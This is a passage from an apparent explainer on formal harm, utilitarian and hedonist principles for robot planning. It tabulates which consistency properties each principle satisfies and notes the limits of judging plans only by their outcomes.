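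| Harmlessness | If a plan is permissible, so is any plan that has no harms beyond that plan's | The three harm principles |
| Consistency preservation | If any plans are available, at least one is permissible | Utilitarianism |
| Aizerman | Removing impermissible plans never makes another plan permissible | Utilitarianism, hedonism |
| Iteration, Cut, Chernoff, Sen and Arrow | Verdicts stay consistent in other ways when the principle is applied again or the options change | All five |

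The last two rows follow the paper's summary table, although the paper's main theorem omits these six properties from its list for hedonism. The table appears to be right, because hedonism compares each plan only with the starting state, so adding or removing other plans can't change a verdict.

Only utilitarianism always permits at least one plan, even when all of them are terrible. The harm principles can rule out every plan, which is useful if the robot can safely stop and ask for help, but dangerous if doing nothing lets people get hurt.

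All five principles satisfy consequential equivalence, so they have the same limitation as final-state scoring. A robot that clears the building by lying to the employees gets the same verdict as one that tells them the truth, unless the modeller records the lie.
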